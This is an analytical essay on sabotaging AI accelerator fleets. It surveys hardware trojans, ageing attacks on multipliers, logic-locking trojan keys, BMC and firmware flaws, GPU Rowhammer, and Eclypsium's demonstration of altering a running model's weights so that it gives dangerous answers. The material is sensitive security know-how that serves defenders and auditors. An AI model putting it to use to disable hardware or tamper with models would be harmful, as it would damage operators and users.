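Trust-Hub is a public collection of circuits with deliberately added trojans, which researchers use to test detection methods. In 2017, Shakya and colleagues counted 91 examples, of which 34 were labeled "denial of service" and only three "degrade performance". The circuits include encryption units, a serial port, two simple microcontrollers and an Ethernet controller with about 102,000 components. They are design files, and most come with a program that triggers the trojan in simulation. The only graphics hardware is a display controller, which has little in common with a GPU used for computing.

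The denial-of-service label covers some very mild payloads. *A Computer Scientist's Evaluation of Publically Available Hardware Trojan Benchmarks* (Slayback, 2015) describes three trojans in encryption circuits that only waste power. They shift the contents of a 128-bit storage register on every clock tick to run down a battery, and a reset stops them. The documentation doesn't include how much power this takes. One of the three starts only after about 2^128 encryptions, which would take around 10^22 years at a billion a second. Wasted power can slow an accelerator already at its power limit, because less is left for useful work, but 128 storage cells would make no visible difference to a chip that draws hundreds of watts.

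Many of the examples do not work when engineers try to turn them into circuits. In *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, Krieg (2023) checked whether each of 83 examples behaved as documented, did harm, stayed hidden and survived synthesis, the automatic step that turns design code into circuits. Only three passed all four tests, and at least one of those leaks a secret key without stopping the chip. In many others, the harmful part existed only in simulation and disappeared during synthesis. Krieg also used software to search for inputs that would trigger one group of serial-port trojans, and in almost every case found none.

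Krieg's standard is strict. An example fails if it adds files that a buyer of the design would notice, even if the payload works, and several serial-port trojans failed because the original port was faulty. The result is therefore poor evidence that disabling trojans are impossible, but 34 is also a poor measure of how many working ways there are to disable a chip. The slowdown examples are even weaker evidence. Krieg left out the trojans that alter wires instead of logic, partly because they come without a clean version for comparison, and found no published experiment that had used them.

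### From a small circuit to a data-centre GPU

Nobody appears to have published a trojan that stops or slows a data-centre GPU, or any chip of similar size. The closest example is a malicious block that LeMay and Gunter modelled on a GPU and ran in a three-core prototype on a gate array. Any app that could display graphics could make the block install a keylogger. Research on trojans in AI accelerators has also focused on other effects. *Hu-Fu* (2018) describes a trojan that changes a neural-network accelerator's results but leaves the chip running. The paper estimates the added circuitry with a simple simulation. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists corrupted models, backdoors and stolen information as possible effects of trojans in GPUs and TPUs, but not shutdown.

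This gap is weak evidence of safety because vendors keep their GPU designs secret, so university researchers have no realistic design to alter, while an insider at a vendor does. To judge whether the small examples scale up, we have to reason from what changes with size.

Trojans are easier to hide in larger chips. A production chip has tens to hundreds of millions of logic cells, the small standard blocks that make up a design, and a trojan would typically take up well under 0.1 percent of the chip. *TROJAN-GUARD* found 92 percent of the trojans in its own collection, but its processor example had only about 1,500 nodes as a graph of connected signals. Popryho and colleagues added trojan-like circuits to designs with 30,000 to 1.8 million nodes and report that leading detectors of the same general type failed to find them.

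That experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers chose hiding places partly because detectors would struggle to find them, and their changes were harmless stand-ins, so the tests did not measure whether a real payload would have worked. They also confirmed that each altered design behaved like the original, but only with the trigger held off. A vendor who compared the two designs without that restriction would have a good chance of finding the change if they had a trustworthy original. There may be no such original if the change was already in the source code or in a block bought from a supplier.

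A payload is harder to get working on a larger chip. A GPU contains thousands of arithmetic units, and vendors routinely switch off a few faulty ones before sale, so a payload that kills one unit does the owner little harm. To stop the whole chip, it has to reach a shared function, which engineers simulate most heavily and every test of a finished chip exercises. More people also work on the design, and any of them may ask what an unexplained circuit is for. A payload can also behave differently in silicon than in simulation. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021) reports a trojan in a manufactured chip that works through changes in power draw. In one encryption core, the researchers planned steps of about 200 microamps and measured about 60. Their trojan could tolerate that error, but a payload that has to stop every chip in a fleet on command might not.

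Someone who knows a GPU's design well and can test the result could therefore plausibly add a disabling payload to it. An outsider working from the published examples would be attempting something well beyond what has been shown to work.

### One slow chip in a large job

An attacker can delay synchronous training without slowing every chip. Each accelerator processes its own share of the data, and all of them must combine their results before any can begin the next step, so they all wait for the slowest chip.

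If a fraction p of the chips in a fleet is slow and a job uses n chips picked at random, the chance that at least one of them is slow is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 0.1 percent of the fleet is slow, a job on 1,024 chips has about a 64 percent chance of including a slow one.

| Chips in the job | 0.01% of chips slow | 0.1% of chips slow |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1,024 | 10% | 64% |
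| 8,192 | 56% | 99.97% |

Suppose 20 accelerators in a fleet of 20,000 run at half speed. On their own, they lose the work of ten chips. If the operator divides the fleet into 19 training jobs of 1,024 chips, about 12 of those jobs will contain at least one slow chip. In the worst case, a slow chip doubles the length of every step in its job, so the 12 jobs lose half their output, equal to the work of about 6,000 chips. The loss may be smaller because part of each step is communication, which the slow chip may not delay. Slow chips affect the answering of users' requests much less, because each request normally needs only a small group of chips.

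This leverage makes the attack easier to detect. Twenty chips running at half speed stand out once someone times each chip alone, although ordinary faults also slow machines, and an operator may replace them without investigating the cause. If the attacker instead slows every chip in the fleet by 5 percent, no chip stands out, but the fleet loses only 5 percent of its speed.

### What spares and restarts can absorb

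Operators of large training jobs already expect chips to fail. The job saves its state at intervals, and when a chip stops, staff or software swap in a spare server and restart from the last save. If the job saves every 30 minutes and the swap takes ten, a dead chip sets the job back 25 minutes on average, which is about 430 chip-hours for a job running on 1,024 chips.

If a slow chip doubles the length of every step and goes unnoticed for a week, the job loses 84 hours, or about 86,000 chip-hours. That is 200 times the loss from a chip that stops, because the job keeps running and nothing prompts anyone to replace the slow chip. Spares are a good defence against scattered shutdowns, but they help against throttling only once somebody has found the slow machine.

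Spare servers also run out. A job on 128 servers with four spares can survive four failures, but not 13 at once, unless the operator can continue with a smaller job. Spares from the same purchase may also carry the same payload. Restarting the whole fleet is better protection against a mass hang, and could have most machines working again within hours if the trigger does not fire again. If the chips are permanently disabled, the operator must wait for new hardware, possibly from the supplier it now distrusts.

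### A shutdown may work only once

After a mass shutdown, investigators have thousands of chips that failed in the same minute, and probably some working chips of the same model to compare them with. Once they identify the trigger, other owners can block it or stop using the chips. The attacker can then no longer use the kill switch, even against targets it has not yet attacked. A state at war might accept that loss in exchange for one long outage at the right moment. It is hard to see why a supplier would accept it, or why a state would if it only wanted to slow a rival's research over several years.

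An attacker can more easily reuse a hang that a restart clears, because it can pass for a bug. A bug in NVIDIA's firmware hung B300 systems after about 60 days of uptime, and an operator who saw a planted hang with the same timing would have little reason to suspect an attack. The planted hang would pass for a bug until the vendor looked for the faulty code and found none. Slowing a few chips could go undetected for even longer, but the attacker could not control when the damage became serious, because that depends on which jobs the operator runs on those chips.

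## Judging payloads that wear a chip out or spoil its results

Even without an attacker, chips wear out and some silently corrupt results, so a payload that causes either problem would be harder to recognise as sabotage than one that stops a chip. It would also be harder to aim, because each chip wears at a different rate, and an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to put the error in the right part of the right computation.

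### How transistors age

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes the threshold voltage. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel that carries the current. Most transistor ageing is damage in or beside this layer. Charge trapped there raises the threshold voltage and makes the transistor switch more slowly.

| Mechanism | When the damage happens | What it does |
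|---|---|---|
| Bias temperature instability | While a steady voltage holds the transistor on, and faster at high temperature | Raises the threshold, though part of the rise disappears after the transistor turns off |
| Hot-carrier injection | Each time the transistor switches, when fast-moving charges enter the insulating layer | Raises the threshold, with no recovery |
| Dielectric breakdown | As defects build up in the insulating layer under voltage | Opens a conducting path through the layer and short-circuits the transistor |

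Research on deliberate ageing has concentrated on negative-bias temperature instability (NBTI), the form of the first mechanism that affects p-type transistors. Chips pair p-type transistors, which turn on when their input is 0, with n-type transistors, which turn on when it is 1. A p-type transistor ages whenever its input is 0, so the data passing through a circuit affects how fast each part wears.

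A rise in a transistor's threshold voltage slows it more when the supply voltage is low. Mashburn, Knechtel and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores*, use a standard approximation in which a transistor's delay is proportional to V / (V − Vth)^1.3, where V is the supply voltage and Vth the threshold. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, put the rise in threshold at close to 50 millivolts over about ten years. With a supply of 0.8 volts and an initial threshold of 0.45 volts, that rise increases a transistor's delay by 22 percent. The delay of a path through the chip increases by roughly half as much if only the p-type transistors have aged.

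The slowdown causes wrong results when signals arrive too late for the chip's clock. Between two ticks, a signal has to pass through a chain of logic circuits and reach a storage element. If the chain has become too slow, the signal arrives after the tick and the storage element keeps its old value. The calculation then continues with the old value, usually without any error message.

Engineers commonly describe the rise in threshold with a power law:

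ΔVth = A · t^n

Here t is the time under stress and n is an exponent well below 1. The factor A rises with voltage, temperature, and the share of time the transistor spends switched on. Mashburn and colleagues take n to be about 1/6, but this example uses 0.2 to simplify the arithmetic. The time needed to reach a fixed shift is then proportional to 1/A^5. If A rises by 20 percent, that time shrinks by a factor of 1.2^5, or about 2.5, so a chip that would have lasted ten years lasts four. With n at 1/6, the factor is 3.0 and the chip lasts 3.3 years. A saboteur needs only a modest increase in A. Firmware can raise A by requesting too much voltage, without any change to the silicon, as a fault in some Intel processors showed.

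Under the same law, ageing is fastest at the start. With n = 0.2, a transistor completes half of its ten-year shift in less than four months.

### Why early wear stays hidden

Designers set a chip's clock slower than a new chip could run, to leave room for ageing. The margin is usually 5 to 10 percent of the clock frequency, according to *MAGIC* (Karimi, Kanuparthi and colleagues, 2015). Until ageing uses up this margin, all the chip's results are correct and its speed is unchanged.

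Accuracy can fall abruptly once a chip has no timing margin left. Sarmadi and colleagues simulated a chip with no such margin that recognised handwritten digits using a neural network of 80 neurons. They expressed ageing as the share of time the transistors spend under stress. Accuracy dropped by 30 percent when that share was 30 percent, and by up to 70 percent when it was 35 percent. Lengthening the clock period by less than 3 percent, from 0.185 to 0.190 nanoseconds, kept accuracy stable almost to the end of the chip's life. Errors that disappear when an operator slows the clock slightly therefore point to slow circuits, whether they aged naturally or not. A trojan that alters results through logic alone would keep altering them at any clock speed.

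Some chips also raise their own voltage as they age. Sensors detect that signals are arriving late, and a controller increases the supply voltage until they arrive on time. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, simulated this for a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers like those in Google's TPU. In the simulation, the voltage climbed from 0.90 to 1.02 volts over ten years. The higher voltage caused more ageing, so the threshold voltage of the p-type transistors rose by 105 millivolts instead of the 73 at constant voltage. Average power was 21 percent higher.

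An operator who records only clock speed would miss all of this. Voltage and power at a given clock speed are better early signs of wear, if the vendor lets customers read them. The simulation assumed an ambient temperature of 25 °C, cooler than the inside of a busy server, so the size of the effect in a real fleet may differ.

### An adder that ages early and still adds correctly

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) is the most direct published attempt to build early wear into an AI accelerator. The attack relies on the fact that numbers can be added in any order. A multiplier consists largely of small adders, each of which adds three bits. Swapping the wires that carry those bits leaves the answer unchanged but alters which transistors receive a 0 most often. Heidary and Joardar chose swaps that put the most stress on the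 slowest paths, so that those paths would be the first to become too slow for the clock. They assume the attacker is a factory or a supplier of circuit blocks. The attack adds no circuitry and needs no trigger.

They tested it on two standard multiplier designs, the array and the Wallace tree, at widths from 6 to 16 bits. All the tests were simulations of a 22-nanometre manufacturing process. For 8-bit multipliers, they found the following extra delay after four years, on top of natural ageing:

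| Share of adders rewired on the slowest path | Array multiplier | Wallace-tree multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 19% | 39% |
| 75% | 25% | 45% |
| 100% | 29% | 48% |

After one year, rewiring the whole path had increased the delay of the array multiplier by 16 percent and that of the Wallace tree by 29 percent. When the simulation also included random manufacturing differences and varied inputs, the one-year increases fell to 13 and 26 percent. Wider multipliers slowed down more. With a tenth of all adders rewired, delay rose by 20 percent over four years in a 16-bit array multiplier and by 9 percent in a 6-bit one.

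A slow path causes an error only for inputs that use it, so rewiring one path did limited harm. Heidary and Joardar assumed a safety margin that covers four years of natural ageing. With the slowest path rewired, 3 percent of the possible input pairs to an 8-bit array multiplier gave late results after four years. With every adder rewired, the share was 16 percent for the 8-bit multiplier and 35 percent for the 16-bit version.

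They then ran neural networks with these errors added to the multiplications. Accuracy held steady in the first years because the margin absorbed the slowdown, and then it fell. After four years the average loss was 51 percentage points for image classifiers, 26 for a network that classified chemical compounds and 14 for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The largest single loss was 64 points. The transformer was BERT, a language model from 2018, and it judged whether sentences were positive or negative, a task where guessing is right about half the time. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how a modern model that writes code would be affected.

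Heidary and Joardar report delay and accuracy over time but give no time to failure, and their four-year figures may overstate the damage even if their one-year figures are right. In their earlier conference paper, *Aging Attack on Systolic Array-based AI accelerators via NBTI-Induced Aging*, the tampered circuit was 11 percent slower than new after a month, 37 percent after a year and 72 percent after four years. But with n at 1/6, the threshold shift should grow by only 26 percent between the first year and the fourth. By the delay formula above and the voltages in the 2026 paper, a circuit 37 percent slower after one year should be a little over 50 percent slower after four.

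The simulations also modelled only one ageing mechanism, NBTI, so the real damage could be worse. They assumed a fixed margin, whereas a chip that raised its own voltage would delay the errors but use more power and wear faster. Nobody has reported fabricating a rewired multiplier and watching it age.

Rewiring is hard to find with a vendor's usual checks. Software that tests whether two circuits compute the same function would pass the altered circuit, because the rewiring doesn't change what it computes. A wire-by-wire comparison would catch the change if the vendor had a trustworthy original design. If the factory made the change, the vendor would have to compare that design with images of the finished chip. Running a few sample chips hot and at high voltage might reveal the change without an original, since the altered multipliers should fail sooner than the vendor's ageing models predict.

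*Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026), by the same researchers, proposes a defence that uses a similar trick. The chip sometimes flips the sign of both numbers before multiplying them, which leaves the product unchanged but moves the stress to other transistors. In simulation, this lengthened a multiplier's life by up to 75 percent. The researchers counted a multiplier as failed once one transistor had lost half its current, whereas others commonly use a loss of 10 to 25 percent. They tested the method only against natural ageing, so it may or may not protect a rewired multiplier.

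### Older ways to age a chip on purpose

The idea of building wear into a chip dates back to at least 2009, when Shiyanovskii, Wolff and colleagues argued in *Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans* that an engineer in a chip factory could adjust the manufacturing process so that chips passed every test when new but wore out within months or a few years. Small adjustments would be enough because a chip's lifetime depends exponentially on several process settings. Factories don't check each chip for wear because even accelerated tests take days. The team supported their argument with equations from reliability engineering but had not built or simulated such a chip.

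Heidary and Joardar later simulated a process trojan of this kind, based on a follow-up paper by the same group. After four simulated years, it caused late results for 2 percent of input pairs, compared with 16 percent when every adder was rewired. Another earlier design, which adds circuits to make some parts of a chip age faster than others, caused them for 7 percent. Heidary and Joardar chose the settings for all three attacks, which weakens the ranking as evidence.

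Software can also age an unaltered chip. Karimi and colleagues wrote a program that holds a processor's slowest path under NBTI stress. In a simulation of one stage of the OpenSPARC T1 processor, the program made that stage 10.9 percent slower after one month, enough to use up a timing margin of 5 to 10 percent, and 16.8 percent slower after six. The possible attackers they described included phone owners who want a free replacement under warranty and a company that hides the program in exported military equipment and starts it remotely, which would amount to a slow kill switch.

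Mashburn and colleagues aimed to make the processor miscalculate and keep running, whereas the previous attack breaks it. They targeted one path in an open-source processor's floating-point unit, which multiplies and adds fractional numbers. Their program aged that path 7.1 times as fast as typical software does. At that rate, a path designed to last five years would fail after about eight months. A separate timing analysis estimated a 13 percent slowdown after two years, more than the assumed margin of 10 percent. The study used no physical processor, but in a simulated calculation the aged unit returned a number of entirely the wrong size.

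Among the standard benchmark programs, one aged the same path 3.4 times as fast as the average, and another only a fifth as fast. Two identical chips running different workloads can therefore wear very differently without sabotage.

Both software attacks require a detailed description of the target's circuits, which outsiders lack for GPUs. The program would also age only the arithmetic units it ran on. In a public cloud, an attacker would presumably have to rent the same chips for months. An operator that runs only its own jobs would have a good chance of noticing a program that kept the hardware busy for months and produced nothing useful.

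### When a worn fleet would fail

Built-in wear acts as its own timer, so it needs no trigger, but its timing is imprecise. A small deliberate change in A can greatly shorten a chip's life, and small accidental differences in A have equally large effects. Suppose an attacker designs a fleet to fail after four years, and temperature, load and manufacturing make A vary by 5 percent in either direction. With n = 0.2, the first chips fail after 3.1 years and the last after 5.2.

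An attacker could not use a wear-out payload to stop a fleet on a chosen day. It would suit someone who can wait and wants a rival's machines to fail early and cost more. Restarting the chips does not help, since the damage is physical. Lowering the clock speed or voltage can extend their life, but the operator loses some of the performance it paid for.

### A wrong key that spoils one class of answers

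An attacker has more control when corrupting results through the chip's logic than when wearing the chip out. One published method misuses logic locking, which is meant to stop factories from making and selling extra copies of a chip. The designer adds circuits that work properly only with a secret key and withholds the key from the factory. A chip with a wrong key miscalculates for a small set of inputs.

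In *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) searched for "trojan keys", wrong keys whose errors fall mainly on one kind of input. A dishonest factory could load one into its extra chips and sell them on the grey market as working parts. The factory would need a legitimately activated chip to study, but not the model's training data.

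The team simulated three accelerators, each with one locked neuron. The largest ran ResNeXt29, a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. When the team attacked two of the classes in separate tests, accuracy on the targeted class fell by 69.5 and 78.6 percentage points. The other classes lost 1.7 points on average, although one lost 5.9. The attackers could not choose which wrong class the network gave. When the team tried to steer pictures into a particular false class on a smaller network, the share that ended up there rose by only 1.15 points on average.

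This was all done in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, so it shows only that suitable keys exist in a model of the hardware. The chip's circuits would match the original design, so an inspector who compared the two would find nothing wrong. A simple accuracy test would work better. If the ten classes are equally common, a loss of 74 points on one and 1.7 on the rest lowers overall accuracy by about 9 points, which is hard to miss. Buying directly from the vendor also helps if the vendor loads the keys itself.

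Other designs are meant to avoid such tests by staying dormant. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits the attack between the chip and the model, so that misclassification happens only when a specially prepared model runs on an altered chip. Each half looks harmless alone, but the attacker has to supply both.

*FINN-Tro* (2026) tested a trojan on real hardware, a PYNQ-Z1 board with a small gate array. The trojan counts operations and then tampers with a classifier's final scores, either periodically or permanently. The automated tools that turn a neural network into a hardware design did not detect it. On the board, accuracy dropped as intended while speed stayed almost normal. The stop-sign trojan by Warnecke and colleagues also ran on a gate array. These two tests are better evidence than a software model that silicon can corrupt a classifier on command, but neither used a manufactured accelerator.

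### From a small classifier to a large model

A finely tuned attack may work less well on a large model. Xu and colleagues expect a single neuron to matter less in a deep network, but they also point out that each hardware unit would then serve many neurons, which might help an attacker. Their attack was strongest on the largest of their three networks, but even that one is tiny by current standards, so their results do not settle the question. A large language model also has no fixed list of ten classes from which an attacker could pick a target. It produces text piece by piece, and an error in one piece may or may not change what follows.

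The damage an error does also depends on where it lands. Xie and colleagues cite measurements in which some parts of a language model tolerated one wrong bit in a thousand and others only one in ten million. An attacker who knew the model could target the sensitive parts, while random errors at a low rate might have no visible effect.

Targeting a particular feature is harder on a general-purpose chip. In the accelerators that Xu and colleagues simulated, a given neuron always ran on the same piece of hardware, so a fault there always affected the same feature of the picture. A GPU divides each calculation into blocks and gives them to whichever units are free. The division changes with the model, the software version and the number of requests being processed together. A fault in one unit would therefore affect different parts of the model from run to run and behave more like noise. To keep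 hitting the same feature, the payload would have to recognise the data itself, and a change of model or number format could prevent it from doing so.

Training adds a further difficulty because the model's parameters change at every step. The best evidence on how errors affect training comes from faulty hardware, with no attacker involved. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared healthy machines with ones that a cloud provider had withdrawn for giving wrong results. Most of the errors were small, but some models still ended up with different parameters, and in some cases there were jumps in the training loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are.

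The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. An attacker who corrupts a long training run could hope to make the model worse, but would have little control over how. An unpredictable loss of quality may still satisfy a state that only wants to slow a rival.

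Operators can undo some of this damage. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) propose watching for suspicious updates and recomputing the latest training step when one appears. This worked well in tests on language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, about a thousandth the size of the largest models.

Recomputing a step catches a trojan less reliably than it catches a random fault. If a payload responds only to the data, the same chip will produce the same error, and so will every other chip that carries the payload. The operator would have to repeat the step on a chip of a different design to see a disagreement. Payloads that depend on a counter are easier to expose, because two chips rarely hold the same count. Worn chips also tend to disagree with one another, because they age differently.

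## Comparing silicon with firmware and server management

Someone who controls an accelerator's firmware, or the systems that manage its server, can stop the chip, slow it, make it wear out faster or corrupt its results without altering the silicon. This usually takes much less time and access than a hardware trojan. An attacker therefore needs a particular reason to alter the silicon, and an auditor needs to know what that reason might be before deciding where to look.

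### How an accelerator server starts

When a technician plugs in a server, the BMC starts first, while the main processor is still off. It runs its own small operating system, checks the fans and power supplies, and switches on the rest of the machine when an administrator tells it to. The main processor then reads its boot firmware from a flash memory chip on the board and runs it. This firmware starts the program that loads the operating system and, if Secure Boot is on, checks that program's signature first.

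The GPU has its own start-up sequence. A small program built into the silicon, which can't be changed after manufacture, loads the GPU's stored firmware and checks the vendor's digital signature on it. The vendor makes signatures with a secret key, and the chip checks them with a matching public key. Changing even one bit of the firmware invalidates the signature, and the chip should refuse to run it. Once the operating system is running, it loads the driver, the software that lets programs on the host use the GPU. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, the driver also loads more signed firmware onto the chip, which manages the GPU while it works.

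New versions arrive through an update channel. The vendor publishes a signed package, the operator's staff download it, and management software copies it to the servers, often through the BMC. A valid signature proves that someone with the vendor's key signed the package and that nobody changed it afterward, but not that the code is safe.

| Part | Can it cut power? | Can it lower clocks? | Can it leave the machine unable to start? |
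|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | It can stop the GPU but not the server | Yes | Yes, for the GPU |
| Host operating system and driver | It can shut the server down | Yes, through ordinary settings | Yes, if it can write to firmware storage |
| BMC | Yes, for the whole server | On many servers, by capping GPU power | Yes, by overwriting the boot firmware or its own |
| Update channel | Only through the firmware it delivers | Only through the firmware it delivers | Yes, by delivering bad firmware |

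The BMC is the most useful of these to someone who wants a kill switch, because one management network usually connects every BMC in a fleet. Administrators can reinstall operating systems through that network. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* explains that security software on the host can't detect what the BMC does, because the BMC works below the operating system. The BMC also collects the temperature and power readings that an operator would consult after a failure, so an intruder who controlled it might be able to falsify them.

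### Flaws in the BMC

*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. They turned nine of these into working attacks. One flaw let them run their own code on the BMC without logging in. From the BMC, they took control of the host's operating system without a password and confirmed that they could turn off Secure Boot by writing to the host's boot flash.

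An attack can also go from the host to the boot flash through the BMC. On NVIDIA's DGX servers with BMC firmware older than version 00.19.07, software on the host could overwrite the boot flash and bypass Secure Boot without BMC credentials. Vulners' *CVE-2022-42275* lists loss of integrity and denial of service as possible results. When a provider rents out whole servers, one customer could damage a machine's boot firmware, and the next customer would receive the faulty machine.

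CVE-2024-54085 is more serious because attackers have used it. (CVE numbers identify flaws in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.) The flaw is in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, and lets an attacker who can reach the BMC's management interface, over the network or from the host, skip the login. It has the maximum severity score of 10.0. According to The Hacker News' *New Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker could control the server remotely, install malware, tamper with firmware, and "brick" the BMC or possibly the boot firmware, leaving it unable to work. Eclypsium, the firmware security company that found the flaw, had disclosed a similar login bypass in the same product in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*.

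AMI released a patch on 11 March 2025, and HPE and Lenovo followed with updates for their servers, according to the security company Greenbone. On 25 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for fixing it. The listing came 106 days after the patch, so some operators had been slow to install it, or attackers had got in before its release. Nobody has publicly described an attacker using the flaw to disable a fleet of accelerators.

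It could still have worked as a kill switch. An intruder on the management network of an unpatched fleet could have turned off every server at once, without having planted anything in the hardware. The operator could turn the servers back on after shutting the intruder out. Repairing bricked boards would take much longer, because a technician may have to handle each one. A team that repairs 20 boards a day would need 125 days for 2,500 servers.

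An operator can block most attacks by this route by installing the patch and keeping the management network separate from everything else, but neither measure stops an insider who has a valid password.

### Changing a model after the checks

In October 2026 Eclypsium researchers demonstrated an attack that remotely altered the weights (parameters) of a running model, changing what it said without stopping the machines. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) described two examples. In one, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it told a person with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The attack took less than a minute and gave the user no sign that anything had changed. CNN reported the research first, and *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) presented it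 as a danger to the major AI models.

The attack works because operators usually check a model's file before or while loading it. After that, the weights sit in host or GPU memory, where any component with enough privilege can change them. Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026), calls this an "integrity gap" between the file that passed the check and the model producing answers. The easiest place to start is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, according to Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026). Memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices also have some control over a running model. Geller also gives a subtler example than the chest-pain answer, in which a coding model starts to choose unsafe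 software components.

This is nearly the same payload as in the stop-sign trojan by Warnecke and colleagues. Eclypsium's version also has to be tailored to the model, but it runs on unaltered hardware, so an attacker doesn't have to tamper with a chip design years ahead or trigger a hidden circuit. The published evidence therefore strongly favours firmware and host software over silicon as a way to corrupt a model's answers.

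何 reported that NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Yet NVIDIA had partnered with Eclypsium on the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's own post, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). The two positions are compatible because the demonstration shows what an attacker can do where the protections are missing or switched off. NVIDIA's reply therefore reassures only customers who have switched them on.

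One such protection is confidential computing, which isolates a customer's work from the host it runs on. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU's version needs a matching feature in the host's main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. This feature treats the server's administrators and virtual-machine software as untrusted. An intruder on the host would then find it much harder to alter the weights but could still turn off the server, because confidential computing protects the work's secrecy and correctness but does not guarantee that it will run.

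Eclypsium's demonstration is strong evidence of what an intruder with privileged access can do, but weaker evidence of how easily someone could get that access, since the attack begins with it. Eclypsium sells firmware monitoring and so has a commercial interest in the threat, although two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings. Reloading the model from a clean file should undo the change, but an intruder who still has access can make the change again.

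### Flipping bits without an implant

An attacker can sometimes corrupt a GPU's memory with only permission to run a program on it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. Researchers had known for years that this worked on ordinary server memory, and in 2025 a University of Toronto team made it work on a GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They called the attack GPUHammer. The university's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports that a single changed bit could cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

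One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractional numbers. Part of each number, the exponent, sets its size in powers of two. In the common 16-bit format, the exponent has five bits, and the highest is worth 16. If that bit changes from 0 to 1, the number grows by a factor of 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. This one weight is then far larger than everything the model adds to it.

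GPUHammer works only if the attacker and the victim share a GPU, which happens in some clouds but not in a fleet where one operator runs only its own jobs. Error correction must also be off. NVIDIA advises turning error correction on, but the Toronto team found that this slowed machine-learning work by up to 10 percent. At the full 10 percent, a fleet of 20,000 accelerators would lose the equivalent of 2,000 of them. The team also warned that future attacks that flip more bits at once might overwhelm error correction.

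In 2026, two teams working separately went further, using bit flips in the memory of NVIDIA's Ampere-generation cards to gain full control of the host processor's memory, and so of the whole machine. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, relays that the attack works only when the IOMMU is disabled, as it is by default in boot settings. The IOMMU limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. A third attack, GPUBreach, reportedly succeeds even when the IOMMU is enabled. Someone who controls the host could alter a model the way Eclypsium did.

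These results apply to cards with GDDR, the memory used in graphics cards and workstations. The largest training accelerators instead use stacked high-bandwidth memory, usually with error correction on. The attacks are therefore a concern for someone renting out shared workstation cards, but so far they are weak evidence of a threat to a large training fleet. They are also a poor way to stop a fleet at a chosen moment, because the attacker has to run a program on each machine.

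### Sabotage and accidents outside the laboratory

Attackers have already disabled large numbers of near-identical devices through software. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders in the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service sent commands to tens of thousands of customers' modems. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' flash memory, so they could no longer connect. Viasat said a factory reset could restore the modems, but shipped about 30,000 replacements to get customers back online quickly.

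This attack is the closest known precedent for a kill switch in a fleet. The intruders reached many modems of the same type through one management system and chose a moment when the outage would do the most harm. They did not need to plant anything in the modems at the factory.

In a larger incident in the United States, about 600,000 routers belonging to one internet provider's customers stopped working over three days in October 2023. The damage was permanent, and the provider had to replace them. Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, found malicious software on the routers and concluded that someone had deliberately destroyed their firmware. It could not recover the code that did this or establish how the attacker had got in. An operator with thousands of dead accelerators might likewise be fairly sure of sabotage but lack the code that carried it out.

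The locks in Newag's trains are a different case because they were in software that the owners had accepted as genuine. A Polish repair company hired security researchers after trains in its workshop refused to start. The researchers reported that the control software immobilised some trains after they had stood for days at the workshops of Newag's competitors, and that a date triggered a fault in at least one train. Newag denies installing the locks. Whoever installed them, the case shows that a lock tied to a date or a place can remain undetected in delivered equipment until someone has a reason to reverse-engineer the software.

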